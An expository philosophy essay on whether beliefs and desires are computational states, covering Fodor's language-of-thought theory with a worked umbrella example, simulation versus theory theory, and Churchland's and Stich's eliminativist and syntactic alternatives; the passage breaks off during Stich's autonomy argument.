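# Folk psychology and computational psychology: whether beliefs and desires are computational states, and which explains unusual cases better

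## What folk psychology and computational psychology are

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do in terms of their beliefs, desires and similar states. Computational psychology is the scientific explanation of mental capacities, such as seeing, reasoning and understanding speech, by processes that operate on internal representations. Both are used to explain some of the same behaviour, and philosophers have argued since about the 1970s over how they are related. Some think beliefs are among the internal states that psychologists describe. Others expect that a finished science will not refer to beliefs and desires at all, and still others think the two kinds of explanation can coexist.

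### One action, explained twice

A woman sees dark cloud through the window and takes an umbrella when she goes out. Her neighbour would explain that she thinks it is going to rain and wants to stay dry. This explanation names a belief and a desire, and neither would be enough alone. If she expected rain but wanted to get wet, or wanted to stay dry but expected sunshine, she would leave the umbrella behind. The philosopher Hugh Mellor uses the umbrella example in *What Is Computational Psychology?*, an exchange with the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. He thinks that the way the two states work together is a large part of what makes one a belief and the other a desire. He adds that her belief would have the same effect if it were false.

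The neighbour's remark relies on the belief-desire principle that an agent tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, add the usual qualification, "all else equal", which covers many exceptions. The woman may want both hands free, think the umbrella is broken, or just forget it. Nobody has managed to list all the exceptions. Even when nothing interferes, the principle doesn't pick out one action. Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, imagines someone who wants a small coffee and has the coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She could buy a large cup and drink half, wait for another customer and buy half of his, or buy a cup and sell half of it. All of these make sense given what she believes and wants, yet everyone expects her to do the first.

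(Some predictions of this sort may not involve beliefs and desires at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) reports a suspicion of the philosopher Daniel Hutto's about a driver who stops at a red light. An onlooker could predict the stop from her beliefs about safety, but Hutto thinks he more likely relies on the plain generalisation that most drivers stop at red lights. The neighbour, too, may know only that people carry umbrellas on dark days.)

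A computational explanation of the same episode starts earlier and goes into more detail. Boden's model for the whole field is David Marr's theory of vision, published in 1982. Marr begins with an array of light intensities at the retina. The visual system turns this into a series of further representations, organised first around the viewer and later around the objects seen, until the woman has a belief about what is out there. *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992) covers the rest with a simple flow chart. Perception and inference supply beliefs, and systems that monitor the body supply some of the desires. A decision-making system takes both as input and produces a decision, and another system works out the movements. The chart is over-simplified, as Stich and Nichols say, but it is useful because it shows "she thinks it will rain" and "she wants to stay dry" as inputs to a mechanism.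 The dispute is about whether the real mechanism has any parts that deserve those labels.

### Beliefs, desires and degrees of belief

Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that could be true or false. If a woman believes that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will rain, their attitudes differ, but the content, or what the attitudes are about, is the same. Content also determines when a belief is true and when a desire is fulfilled. The woman's belief is true if it rains, and her desire to stay dry is fulfilled if she stays dry.

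At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. When the woman looks at the cloud and thinks "rain", her belief is active, or "occurrent" in philosophical terms. Her belief that umbrellas keep off water is a standing belief. She has it all day, and it helps explain what she does, though she may not have thought about it for years. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also distinguish tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would agree to at once. Their example is the belief that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Anyone who holds that beliefs are stored representations has to explain tacit beliefs separately, since presumably nobody had stored that sentence.

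Everyday talk mostly treats belief as all or nothing. Many cognitive scientists work instead with degrees of belief, or credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose the woman's credence in rain is 0.3, and a soaking would be ten times as bad for her as carrying an umbrella. If carrying it counts as a loss of 1, going without has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she does better to take it. But it would be odd to say that she believes it will rain, because she thinks it probably won't. The neighbour would then have predicted her action correctly but got her reason slightly wrong. Whether belief and credence are two kinds of state, or one reduces to the other, is still an open question.

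### Computation, syntax and content

Computing, in the sense relevant here, means transforming representations step by step according to fixed rules. Michael Rescorla writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* that a full computational model must include a description of the representations, a list of the elementary operations on them, and the rules for when each operation applies.

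On the classical picture, the rules respond to a representation's syntax, meaning formal properties such as the shapes and order of its symbols, and ignore its content. For example, a machine might follow the rule "given a string of the form *if P then Q*, and the string *P*, write *Q*". It will pass from "if the sky is black then rain is coming" and "the sky is black" to "rain is coming" without knowing anything about weather. The same rule works on sentences about chess. It is a result from logic that, if the designer chooses such rules well, true premises lead only to true conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives John Haugeland's slogan for this, which was that if you look after the syntax, the semantics (the content) will look after itself.

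Boden defines computational psychology as the study of how computational processes construct, organise and transform mental representations. Mellor accepts that vision may work this way and doubts that much else does. To believe that it will rain, to fear it and to hope for it are three attitudes with a single content. If computation only turns contents into other contents, it cannot tell the three apart, yet people who fear rain and people who hope for it behave differently. And when a fear that it will rain hardens into a belief that it will, the representation has not changed at all. So something other than content has to separate the attitudes. For Mellor it is their causal role: what brings the state about, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads the person to do. (The view that such roles define mental states is called functionalism.)

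There is a fairly good reply to the charge that computational psychology has no room for the difference between believing and desiring. A computational system can use the same representation in different ways. Philosophers often speak of a sentence in the "belief box", a metaphor for how the system treats what it stores. The same sentence in a "desire box" would have the same content but different effects. A good part of Mellor's point remains true, though, because even a complete list of someone's representations would not be enough to work out what she believes and what she merely wants.

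Many computational models contain no sentences, or at least none that anyone wrote into them. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that changes with the input. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its own activation: *a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ). During training, a learning algorithm compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A language model is a very large network that engineers train on text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It writes one token at a time, adding each new token to the input before predicting the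 next. Developers usually train it further, on sample answers and with rewards, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of just continuing a document. In ordinary use after training, the weights stay fixed and the activations change with every token.

None of this mentions beliefs or rules them out. Engineers can build a symbol-manipulating machine out of a neural network, so a system with weights and activations may also have symbols. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes the theory as a cluster of positions, though outsiders tend to see it as one doctrine. The version with language-like symbols looks biologically implausible, while the neural-network version has traditionally had trouble with logical reasoning. Recent work borrows from both.

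### How people attribute beliefs and desires

The neighbour has probably never seen the belief-desire principle written down, but according to the theory theory, he uses it anyway. On this view, he has a mostly tacit theory of how minds work, in the way that a fluent speaker has a grammar she could not state. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of that theory, much as "electron" is a term of physics.

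Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the main alternative in 1986. Stich and Nichols explain it with the example of an aeronautical engineer who wants to predict how a new plane will behave. She can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. The neighbour can use the second method without building anything, because he has a human decision-making system of his own. He gives it a pretend belief that rain is coming and a pretend desire to stay dry, keeps it from controlling his actions, and takes its decision as his prediction of hers. Morton, following Heal, gives a simpler case. To predict what someone else will say when asked for 120 × 13, a person works out the answer and assumes the other will get it right.

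Stich and Nichols argue against the simulation account, but they explain that it would undermine one argument for doing away with beliefs and desires. Philosophers who make that argument say that folk psychology is a false theory. If people attribute beliefs without using a theory, there is no theory to be false. The two accounts also differ on which minds folk psychology should cover. A simulation is only as good as the likeness between the two minds, just as a wind tunnel test is no help if the model is of a different plane, whereas a theory could in principle cover creatures quite unlike the person who holds it.

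Experiments with children have not settled the dispute between theory theorists and simulationists. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a child watches someone move a sweet from one container to another while a second person is away, and then says where the second person will look for it. Children under about four tend to name the sweet's new location. A theory theorist can say that these children lack a principle, roughly that people do not come to believe what they had no chance to observe, while a simulationist can say that they fail to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation. Morton argues that the simulationist must still explain how older children know what to leave out, and that the theory theorist credits older children with a theory of inference far too unwieldy to use.

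His own proposal, which he calls a speculation, combines the two. People have a thin core theory, the "category theory", which holds that there are states that represent how things are, states that represent how the person wants them to be, and some kind of reasoning that leads from these to action. People then use simulation to predict where that reasoning is likely to lead. A "how-to manual", a loose collection of rules of thumb and tricks for particular individuals, guides the simulation, for example by leaving out what the other person cannot see or allowing for their being bad at arithmetic. This explains the coffee machine example, since people expect others to reason in the way that comes naturally to them.

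The core theory in this proposal does not assume that people are rational, so it is as compatible with wishful thinking as with valid argument. If Morton is right, folk psychology's mistakes about strange cases may come from the simulation or the manual, and the categories of belief and desire themselves may survive. His proposal is therefore more hopeful for folk psychology than a view that makes the idea of a rational agent part of what "belief" means.

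### What "identification" can mean

The question whether folk psychology can be identified with computational psychology runs together three claims of different strength.

The most demanding is the identity view, on which every belief is a particular computational state. On this view, the woman's belief that it will rain is an internal state that helps cause her hand to reach for the umbrella. Hilary Putnam offered an early version in 1967, in which mental states are the machine states of something like a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer. In Jerry Fodor's better-known version, a belief is a relation to a sentence in an inner code.

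A different claim is that science will keep the generalisations of folk psychology, including the belief-desire principle. One can accept this claim and reject the identity view, as Mellor nearly does. He thinks that people really have beliefs and that beliefs really cause actions, but that a belief is a property of the whole person. When a car speeds up, its carburettor opens, but that opening is not the car's acceleration. In the same way, he says, no change inside the woman is her change of belief. One can also accept the identity view and reject the claim about generalisations. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that psychologists should state their laws in terms of syntax alone, while granting that mental states have content. A mind could therefore have an inner state for each belief even if psychologists had no need to say what the beliefs are about.

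Some sciences already use such generalisations. Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, cites the theory of planned behaviour in social psychology, which predicts what people will do from their beliefs, intentions, social norms and sense of control over the outcome. He argues that "belief" in such a theory is as scientific as "time" is in physics, whatever its origins. That seems correct, so using the word "belief" does not by itself make an explanation folk psychology. Whether a theory of the underlying computations will also need the word is still an open question.

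The weakest claim is that the two are compatible. By 1983 Putnam had come to hold something like this view, expecting scientists to build purely formal models of the mind while people went on interpreting one another as before. How easily the two can be compatible depends on how much the neighbour is claiming. A later revision of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that discusses the red light contrasts "heavy-duty" with "light-duty" readings. On a heavy-duty reading, he means that an inner state with that content caused her to act, so a discovery about her brain could prove him wrong. On a light-duty reading, he is only using a handy device for predicting her, as in Daniel Dennett's account of the "intentional stance", and hardly any such discovery could prove him wrong. Morton doubts that many people would defend the extreme light-duty position, because folk psychology makes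 substantial claims about why people act. The replacement view, or eliminativism, denies all three claims.

Nearly every view can give a sensible account of a woman with an umbrella, so the harder tests are unusual cases, which depart from the rational, human pattern that the neighbour takes for granted. She might take the umbrella on a cloudless morning out of habit, or go back nine times to check that she has it while knowing that she does. She might give a reason for taking it that had nothing to do with her taking it, or be certain, against all the evidence, that the rain is meant for her. Habit, compulsion, mistaken self-explanation and delusion all occur in human beings, who at least share the neighbour's kind of mind. An artificial agent does not, and a language model that advises her to take an umbrella may have reached the advice in a way that he could not simulate from his own experience.

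## Beliefs and desires as computational states

The best-known version of the identity view is Jerry Fodor's. He argued from 1975 onwards that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. On his account, believing that it will rain means having a sentence in one's head that means "it will rain" and functions as a belief. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, notes that defenders of the view mean this literally. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, rejects the view but illustrates how literal it is. She writes that with the right brain scanner and enough psychology, one could point at a particular bit of someone's brain and truthfully call it his belief that snow is white.

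### Fodor's theory

Fodor set out the theory most compactly in "The Persistence of the Attitudes", the opening chapter of his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, which Bermúdez reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). He wants to vindicate folk psychology, that is, to show that a respectable science could recognise states much like beliefs and desires. On his account, such states must be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled, depending on how the world is. They must also cause behaviour and other mental states, and everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. He admits that he doesn't know how many of those generalisations must be true.

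*Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), a critical review of the book, argues on Fodor's behalf that beliefs need to be recognised by a science because people care about them as explanations of behaviour. If no science recognises any such states, those explanations are false. Comfortable chairs and Picasso prints don't need this recognition, since nobody doubts that they exist even though no science recognises them.

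The theory consists of a claim about attitudes and a claim about thinking. According to the first, a creature believes that P if and only if it stands in a certain computational relation to an inner representation that means P. In symbols, with *R* for that relation:

*O* believes that *P* ⟺ there is an *M* such that *R*(*O*, *M*) and *M* means that *P*.

A desire can involve the same representation as a belief, but the relation to it is different. The second claim is that thinking is a causal process in which one inner representation brings about another. The two claims are separable, since someone could hold that beliefs are relations to representations but deny that thinking responds only to the form of those representations. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) distinguishes the two claims and accepts both.

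The representations have to be sentence-like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, most defenders have in mind a language with words that combine into sentences, meanings that depend on the words and their arrangement, and usually counterparts of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The inner language presumably has no sounds. When a person thinks that it is cloudy and cold, her thought literally contains the representation she uses when she thinks only that it is cloudy.

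### The umbrella case, step by step

A toy machine shows how this could work. Suppose the woman's inner language has the words CLOUD, RAIN, DRY and UMBRELLA, where UMBRELLA is short for "I take the umbrella". Before she looks out of the window, her belief box holds the sentences IF CLOUD THEN RAIN, IF RAIN THEN (NOT DRY UNLESS UMBRELLA), and CAN UMBRELLA. Her desire box holds DRY.

The machine follows an inference rule and an action rule. The inference rule applies within the belief box: given IF P THEN Q and P, add Q. The action rule applies to both boxes. If the desire box holds P, and the belief box holds NOT P UNLESS Q and CAN Q, it puts Q in a third box, for intentions. (This is the belief-desire principle in mechanical form.) Then:

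1. The visual system puts CLOUD in the belief box.
2. The inference rule finds IF CLOUD THEN RAIN alongside CLOUD, and adds RAIN.
3. The same rule finds the longer conditional alongside RAIN, and adds NOT DRY UNLESS UMBRELLA.
4. The action rule matches DRY in the desire box with DRY in the new belief, finds CAN UMBRELLA, and puts UMBRELLA in the intention box.
5. The motor system reaches for the umbrella.

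The rules depend only on syntax, so an engineer could replace RAIN with X17 throughout without changing what the hand does. Fodor compares syntax to the shape of a key, which determines which locks it opens. Even so, the sentences added at steps 2 and 3 follow logically from the ones already there.

The machine also handles the variations on the umbrella example. With NOT DRY in the desire box, the action rule does not apply and the umbrella stays where it is. If the dark shape in the sky is smoke from a bonfire, CLOUD is false, but the remaining steps still go ahead. A realistic model would have to represent how much she minds getting wet and how likely rain is, and this one can represent neither.

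### The arguments for it

Fodor starts from how well folk psychology predicts behavior. If a visiting lecturer says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight on Thursday, he is usually there when his hosts drive to the airport. Physics would not help them work out where his body will be, so the practical method is to ask him. Fodor adds that this works outside the laboratory, on strangers, and without controlled conditions.

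Some philosophers reply that the success is an illusion. The lecturer might be lying, or talking in his sleep. With "all else equal" added, "people do what they say they will do" may only mean "they do it unless they don't", which no event could disprove. Fodor answers that geology has the same problem. A meandering river erodes its outer bank, unless it freezes or somebody builds a dam. Geologists can't list all the exceptions in their own vocabulary, because "dam" isn't a geological term, yet their generalisation isn't empty. Exceptions in one science usually have to be explained by another, and he expects the same of folk psychology, for example when a stroke leaves someone unable to recognise familiar objects.

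The geology comparison seems right, so failures in unusual cases do not by themselves refute the view. But the argument from prediction gives little support to inner sentences in particular, because other theorists can accept that folk psychology predicts well and explain its success differently. Fodor concedes in a note that a theory could be both indispensable and false.

Fodor draws more support from the resemblance between trains of thought and arguments. At the end of "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes explains how he came to suspect a snake. The danger could not have come through the door or window, the bell-rope was a dummy, the bed was clamped to the floor beneath it, and the doctor kept creatures from India. These considerations caused his suspicion, and he expects them to convince Watson too. So the causes of a belief are often also good grounds for it. An older theory, associationism,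 held that one thought leads to another by association. But a cloud may remind the woman of a childhood holiday as easily as of rain, and Fodor thinks nobody ever explained rational thinking by such associations. The toy machine reproduces a little rational thinking at steps 2 and 3.

This is the best of Fodor's arguments because it explains how a physical process could respect meaning, which no one could explain well before computers. It shows that inner sentences would be enough for this. In 1987, Fodor also thought no other available theory could explain it. That is much less clear now that neural networks trained on text can produce valid arguments without anyone having written the rules into them. The networks may have developed something like symbols in training, but someone would have to examine their internal workings to find out.

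The argument from systematicity starts with language. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This is to be expected if people learn words and ways of combining them, but puzzling if they learn whole sentences one at a time, as tourists do from a phrase book. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* explains the step from language to thought. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor concludes that thoughts, too, have parts that can be recombined. He prefers this argument to the one from productivity, which relies on the claim that people can think indefinitely many thoughts, because a sceptic can reply that any real person only ever thinks a finite number.

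Klempner accepts that thought is systematic but denies that this requires inner sentences. In her view, a belief is a complicated disposition to behave, and people can have systematic dispositions whatever is in their heads. But this doesn't explain why the dispositions come in such regular families, which is what Fodor wanted to know. A better objection is that sentences aren't the only representations with parts that can change places. For example, a map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church. So systematicity is good evidence that thoughts have structure, but weaker evidence that they are structured like sentences.

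Logically complex beliefs give Fodor's view stronger support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that if Plácido Domingo doesn't sing, then either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be cancelled. It is hard to see how a map could represent this belief, because the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is a disjunction of two maps.

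### Beliefs that nothing stores, and a chess program

Tacit beliefs, such as the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, look like counterexamples to the theory, and there are indefinitely many of them.

Fodor replies that his theory only has to fit the core cases. Chemists identify water with H₂O, and nobody thinks the impurities in the Charles River refute them. The core cases for his theory are attitudes that figure as episodes in a mental process, as RAIN does at step 3. His motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The belief about Jupiter needs no sentence as long as it plays no part in anyone's thinking. The person only has to be disposed to produce one. Fodor suggests that a person's unstored beliefs are whatever follows from her active ones by principles of inference that she accepts. Taken strictly, this would credit anyone who accepts the rules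 of arithmetic with believing every theorem that follows from them, which is far too many. He accepts some vagueness here because these beliefs play no causal role.

However, some beliefs seem to cause actions without being brought to mind. In his exchange with Boden, Mellor says that he turns on a tap because he believes that water flows only through open taps, although he doesn't think about this each time. Fodor could say that the sentence occurs unconsciously every time. He could also say that the connection between wanting water and turning the tap is built into the machinery. In that case, no belief with that content caused the action, and Mellor's explanation of his own behaviour is mistaken. Either account might be true, and an onlooker couldn't tell which, because they would attribute the belief in both cases.

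Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, avoids the choice by treating a belief as a disposition to use a suitable representation in reasoning and decisions. This account covers the Jupiter case without making an exception for it, and it retains inner representations. Kaye accepts that scientific explanations of the mind may include little about beliefs as such, although beliefs would still count as scientifically real. His position is therefore more modest than Fodor's.

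Daniel Dennett's chess example, from his 1977 review of Fodor's first book on the subject, raises a similar difficulty. A designer of chess programs said of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett points out that nothing in the program, at any level, amounts to the instruction "get the queen out early". The tendency emerges from other things the program does. He sees no reason why ordinary talk of beliefs should match the processes in people's heads any more closely.

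Fodor replies by distinguishing rules from the representations they operate on. The program has to represent the positions of the pieces explicitly, because its computations are operations on those representations, but it need not represent every rule it conforms to. Similarly, the toy machine's inference rule isn't in any of the boxes. Some rules have to be built in, because a computer whose principles were all merely written down inside it would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the principles chalked on it. The theory would require an explicit representation of the queen rule only if the program consulted that rule as a step in its operation, and it never does.

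The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this reply, which does make the theory consistent with the example. The designer's remark was good folk psychology, because it attributed an attitude and yielded correct predictions, but Fodor has to treat that attitude as derivative or say that the program didn't have it. A second program could play exactly the same games by consulting an explicit queen rule, and it would have the attitude in the full sense. Folk psychologists, who go by behaviour, would describe both programs in the same way. So the states that the identity view picks out are at best a subset of those that people attribute to one another, and nobody knows how large a subset. The comparison with water is a little misleading here, because chemists can test a sample from the Charles for purity, whereas psychologists have no general test for whether a given belief occurred as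 an episode in someone's thinking.

Conversely, some representations have no corresponding belief. Fodor imagines a little man in the head who ties shoelaces by reading out a manual to a crew of still simpler workers. A psychologist might find inner instructions to bend particular fingers, but the person tying the shoe has no attitudes towards them. Marr's theory of vision also posits representations without matching beliefs. Mellor remarks that he had no beliefs about arrays of light intensity on his retinas before he read Marr, and that acquiring the concepts has not improved his eyesight. These mismatches are less of a problem for Fodor. Physics vindicates the everyday category of liquids even though it counts glass as a liquid, and he expects psychology to redraw the boundary of the attitudes similarly.

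### How far computation reaches

Mellor's larger complaint is that computation can explain little more than how people get from one belief to another. Part of the complaint is that computation by itself can't distinguish believing from fearing. He also thinks that computation has a built-in standard of success, leading from truths to truths, and that only belief and perception aim at truth. A person who believes P and Q together can infer P, but a person who fears P and Q together may not fear P at all, because only Q may worry him. And if one fear leads him to another, there is nothing good about the second fear coming true whenever the first does.

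He applies this to action. The neighbour can compute what the woman will do from what she believes and wants, but this does not show that her action results from a computation in her. We can also compute a bubble's surface area from its volume, although the bubble doesn't do any computing.

Mellor is right about the bubble, but his argument against computed action is less convincing. Step 4 in the umbrella machine depends on which box each sentence is in, and it is as mechanical as step 2. It succeeds if it picks actions that get the agent what she wants, even though it doesn't lead from truths to truths. Fodor says that everyone who predicts other people relies on an implicit decision theory. Mellor hasn't shown that people couldn't have an action rule, and whether they do is an empirical question.

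The more serious limit on a computational account may lie in the part of the mind that Mellor was willing to concede to it. To decide whether the cloud means rain, the woman might draw on the forecast, the wind, a neighbour's bonfire, or almost anything else she believes. The toy machine's inference rule applies to only two sentences at a time and cannot identify which of thousands are relevant. Kaye thinks that if reasoning consists of explicit beliefs bearing on one another in this open-ended way, the prospects for a strict computational account of it are rather dim. Fodor, the leading defender of beliefs as computational states, came to much the same conclusion. In a memoir of him, Rey (2018) lists among his main proposals a scepticism about any computational theory of central cognition, where beliefs are formed.

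Content raises a different problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. A person on Earth and her exact physical double there both say "water is wet", but most people would say her belief is about water and her double's is about XYZ. Their inner workings are identical, so a machine driven by syntax would treat the two beliefs alike. According to Jones and colleagues, Fodor responds by giving psychology a "narrow" content that the doubles share. This is a function from surroundings to ordinary content, which yields a belief about water on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. Jones and colleagues object, fairly, that a narrow content isn't true or false until someone specifies the surroundings, so states classified this way may fail Fodor's own requirement that attitudes be true or false. The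 states Fodor identifies with computational states are therefore similar to what people ordinarily mean by beliefs, but not the same.

### The revival of the language of thought

Fodor originally argued for the inner language on the grounds that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the later arguments, including the one from systematicity, as inferences to the best explanation. Neural-network models became popular in the 1980s, and by this century many people regarded the hypothesis as a relic. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) argue in *The best game in town* that the evidence for it has been growing, though they say the hypothesis was never really "the only game in town", as its defenders used to claim.

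They define a language of thought by six properties that tend to occur together, and don't insist on all of them in every case:

- It has separate parts. Someone can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- The parts keep their identity when they change roles, as John does between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
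- It applies predicates to subjects, so that the result can be true or false.
- It has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Its representations are available for automatic inference, without help from spoken language.
- It can represent an abstract category such as *bottle* with no particular shape or colour.

They set aside systematicity, which has already been much discussed, and look for evidence where a language of thought seems least likely, in object perception, in infants and animals, and in adults' quick, automatic judgements. They also draw on computational models of learning. They conclude that sentence-like representations are widespread in the mind, alongside image-like ones, associations, and perhaps structures like those of deep neural networks.

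The journal printed around thirty commentaries. One objection was that the survey mostly shows how a researcher *could* interpret various findings in terms of inner sentences, and directly compares that interpretation with its rivals in only one case, a study of how people learn concepts. Another was that the hypothesis is a useful simplification of processes that don't meet its requirements. Hartshorne and his co-authors were friendlier, agreeing that language-like representations belong in the best account of the mind, but they think nobody will understand these representations in isolation from neural networks. Colombo's 2026 overview found recent work borrowing from both traditions, which fits their position better than the view that either side has won.

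Even if Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are right about everything, their survey is not enough to establish the identity view. They chose vision and automatic processing because these are unlike deliberate thought, but the representations involved are often of a kind the woman has no beliefs about, such as Marr's arrays of light. The survey is therefore better evidence that the mind uses inner sentences than that her belief about the rain is one of them.

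## Science without beliefs and desires

Inner sentences need not be beliefs, and some philosophers have argued that psychology should stop appealing to beliefs. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace folk psychology, and he also rejects inner sentences. In 1983, Stephen Stich kept inner sentences but proposed that psychologists stop using their meanings to explain behaviour.

### Churchland's case

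Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that folk psychology may well be a radically false theory, which a completed neuroscience will displace instead of absorbing. To show that it is a theory at all, he compares some of its laws with a law of physics:

- If *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.
- If *x* fears that *p*, *x* desires that not-*p*.
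- If *x* hopes that *p* and discovers that *p*, *x* is pleased that *p*.
- If *x* believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, *x* believes that *q*.

The physical law relies on relations between numbers, and the psychological ones rely on relations between propositions, such as negation and entailment. Churchland thinks that is the only difference in structure.

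Most people would say they know they have beliefs simply by noticing them. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, trace one reply to this view back to a story Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. In the story, our ancestors' language describes only public objects. A genius called Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they are silent, and he supposes that something like speech goes on inside them. He teaches this theory to his neighbours, who apply it to one another and later, with training, to themselves, until they can report their own thoughts without observing their own behaviour. Nobody thinks this happened, but the people in the story would talk about their thoughts just as we do, and Jones's theory might still be wrong. Churchland compares people's certainty that they have beliefs with the certainty of those who looked up and saw the heavens turn.

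He makes three complaints about folk psychology. First, it leaves much of mental life unexplained, including mental illness. Second, it has stagnated. We explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did, and the main change has been that we apply the theory to fewer things, since people once explained the wind and the sea by attributing moods to them. Third, it doesn't fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are combining into a single account of human beings, and belief and desire have no place in it so far. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

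Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answer all three. They see no reason to expect one theory to explain both why people act and how they sleep. People once expected theories of light to explain facts that concern the physiology of the eye, and this held optics back. On stagnation, they suggest that Europeans now explain behaviour more by situations and unconscious motives, and less by fixed character, than they did in Jane Austen's time. They also doubt that progress is the right test. Someone who judges that a camel died for lack of water is using causal knowledge that has barely changed in a thousand years, but this doesn't make the judgement any worse.

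Their reply about fit matters most, because Churchland's case depends mainly on that complaint. They agree that nobody is likely to reduce folk psychology neatly to neuroscience. But on Donald Davidson's view, every particular mental event is a particular brain event, even though no strict laws connect *kinds* of mental event with kinds of brain event. The woman's belief that it will rain could be one sort of event in her brain, and her neighbour's belief that it will rain could be another sort in his. Both beliefs would exist, and both could cause actions. So folk psychology's poor fit with neuroscience doesn't show that it is false, though Churchland could still be suspicious of it. The reply also gives Fodor less than he wanted, because beliefs would be real but wouldn't form a kind that neuroscientists could discover.

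A functionalist would add that neuroscience was never the right place to look for beliefs, since a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Churchland replies by imagining an alchemist who uses the same defence. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shiny and easy to melt. Confronted with modern chemistry, an alchemist might have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. A substance is in that state if it reflects light, liquefies when heated and so on, and no discovery about atoms could show otherwise. This defence would have saved a bad theory, so Churchland doesn't trust it as a defence of folk psychology.

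The comparison with alchemy shows that a theory's defenders can't rescue it just by redefining its terms. It doesn't show that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy, and folk psychology does predict a good deal. Churchland says that the alchemists' successes came mostly from skills they learned as apprentices rather than from their theory. To complete the parallel, he would have to show that people's success in predicting one another also owes little to the belief-desire principle. That may be true if the simulation account is correct, but that account also casts doubt on his premise that folk psychology is a theory.

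Another common objection is that the view refutes itself. To assert it is to express a belief, so if there are no beliefs, the assertion is just noise. Paul Churchland answers with a parallel borrowed from Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century critic could have told someone who denied vital spirit that, if he was right, he had no vital spirit and must be dead. Both objections assume the theory that is in dispute. That seems a fair answer, but Paul Churchland still needs another account of what assertions are. He offers a sketch, which he admits lacks substance. Brain states might turn out to be something like solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sincere utterance might be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape. It would carry real information about the brain state but leave out most of the detail.

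### Stich's syntactic theory

Stich's 1983 proposal was much closer to Fodor's view. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, a chapter of the book where he made the proposal, Stich asks what it would take for sentences in the head to be beliefs. He imagines a tiny screen inside someone's skull that displays English sentences. If it showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take those sentences for the person's beliefs. To be beliefs, the sentences would have to match what the person believes and have the right effects. For example, if a surgeon covered up "Sven is an Italian", the person should stop inferring that Sven loves pasta.

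Stich wanted psychologists to study the effects of mental states without considering their meanings, so for the umbrella machine they would work with X17 and ignore RAIN. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, quotes his earlier instructions for building such a theory. The psychologist first specifies a set of abstract formulas and their structure. She then supposes that each person has brain states that correspond to these formulas, though a formula may correspond to different brain states in different people. Finally, she states laws that use the formal relations between the formulas to describe which brain states cause which. Crane describes how Stich replaces beliefs and desires with "B-states" and "D-states". The woman has a B-state with one formula and a D-state with another, and together they cause her to reach for the umbrella, though the theory gives neither formula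 a meaning.

One of Stich's reasons was that ordinary attributions of content are vague and depend on context, as he tried to show with the case of Mrs T, a woman who was losing her memory. Another was an argument he had published in 1978, which he calls the autonomy argument:

1. A state that psychologists properly use to explain behaviour must depend only on the subject's current internal physical state. Exact physical duplicates must therefore share all such states.
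2. Ordinary content depends on other things as well.
3. So psychologists should not use ordinary content to explain behaviour.

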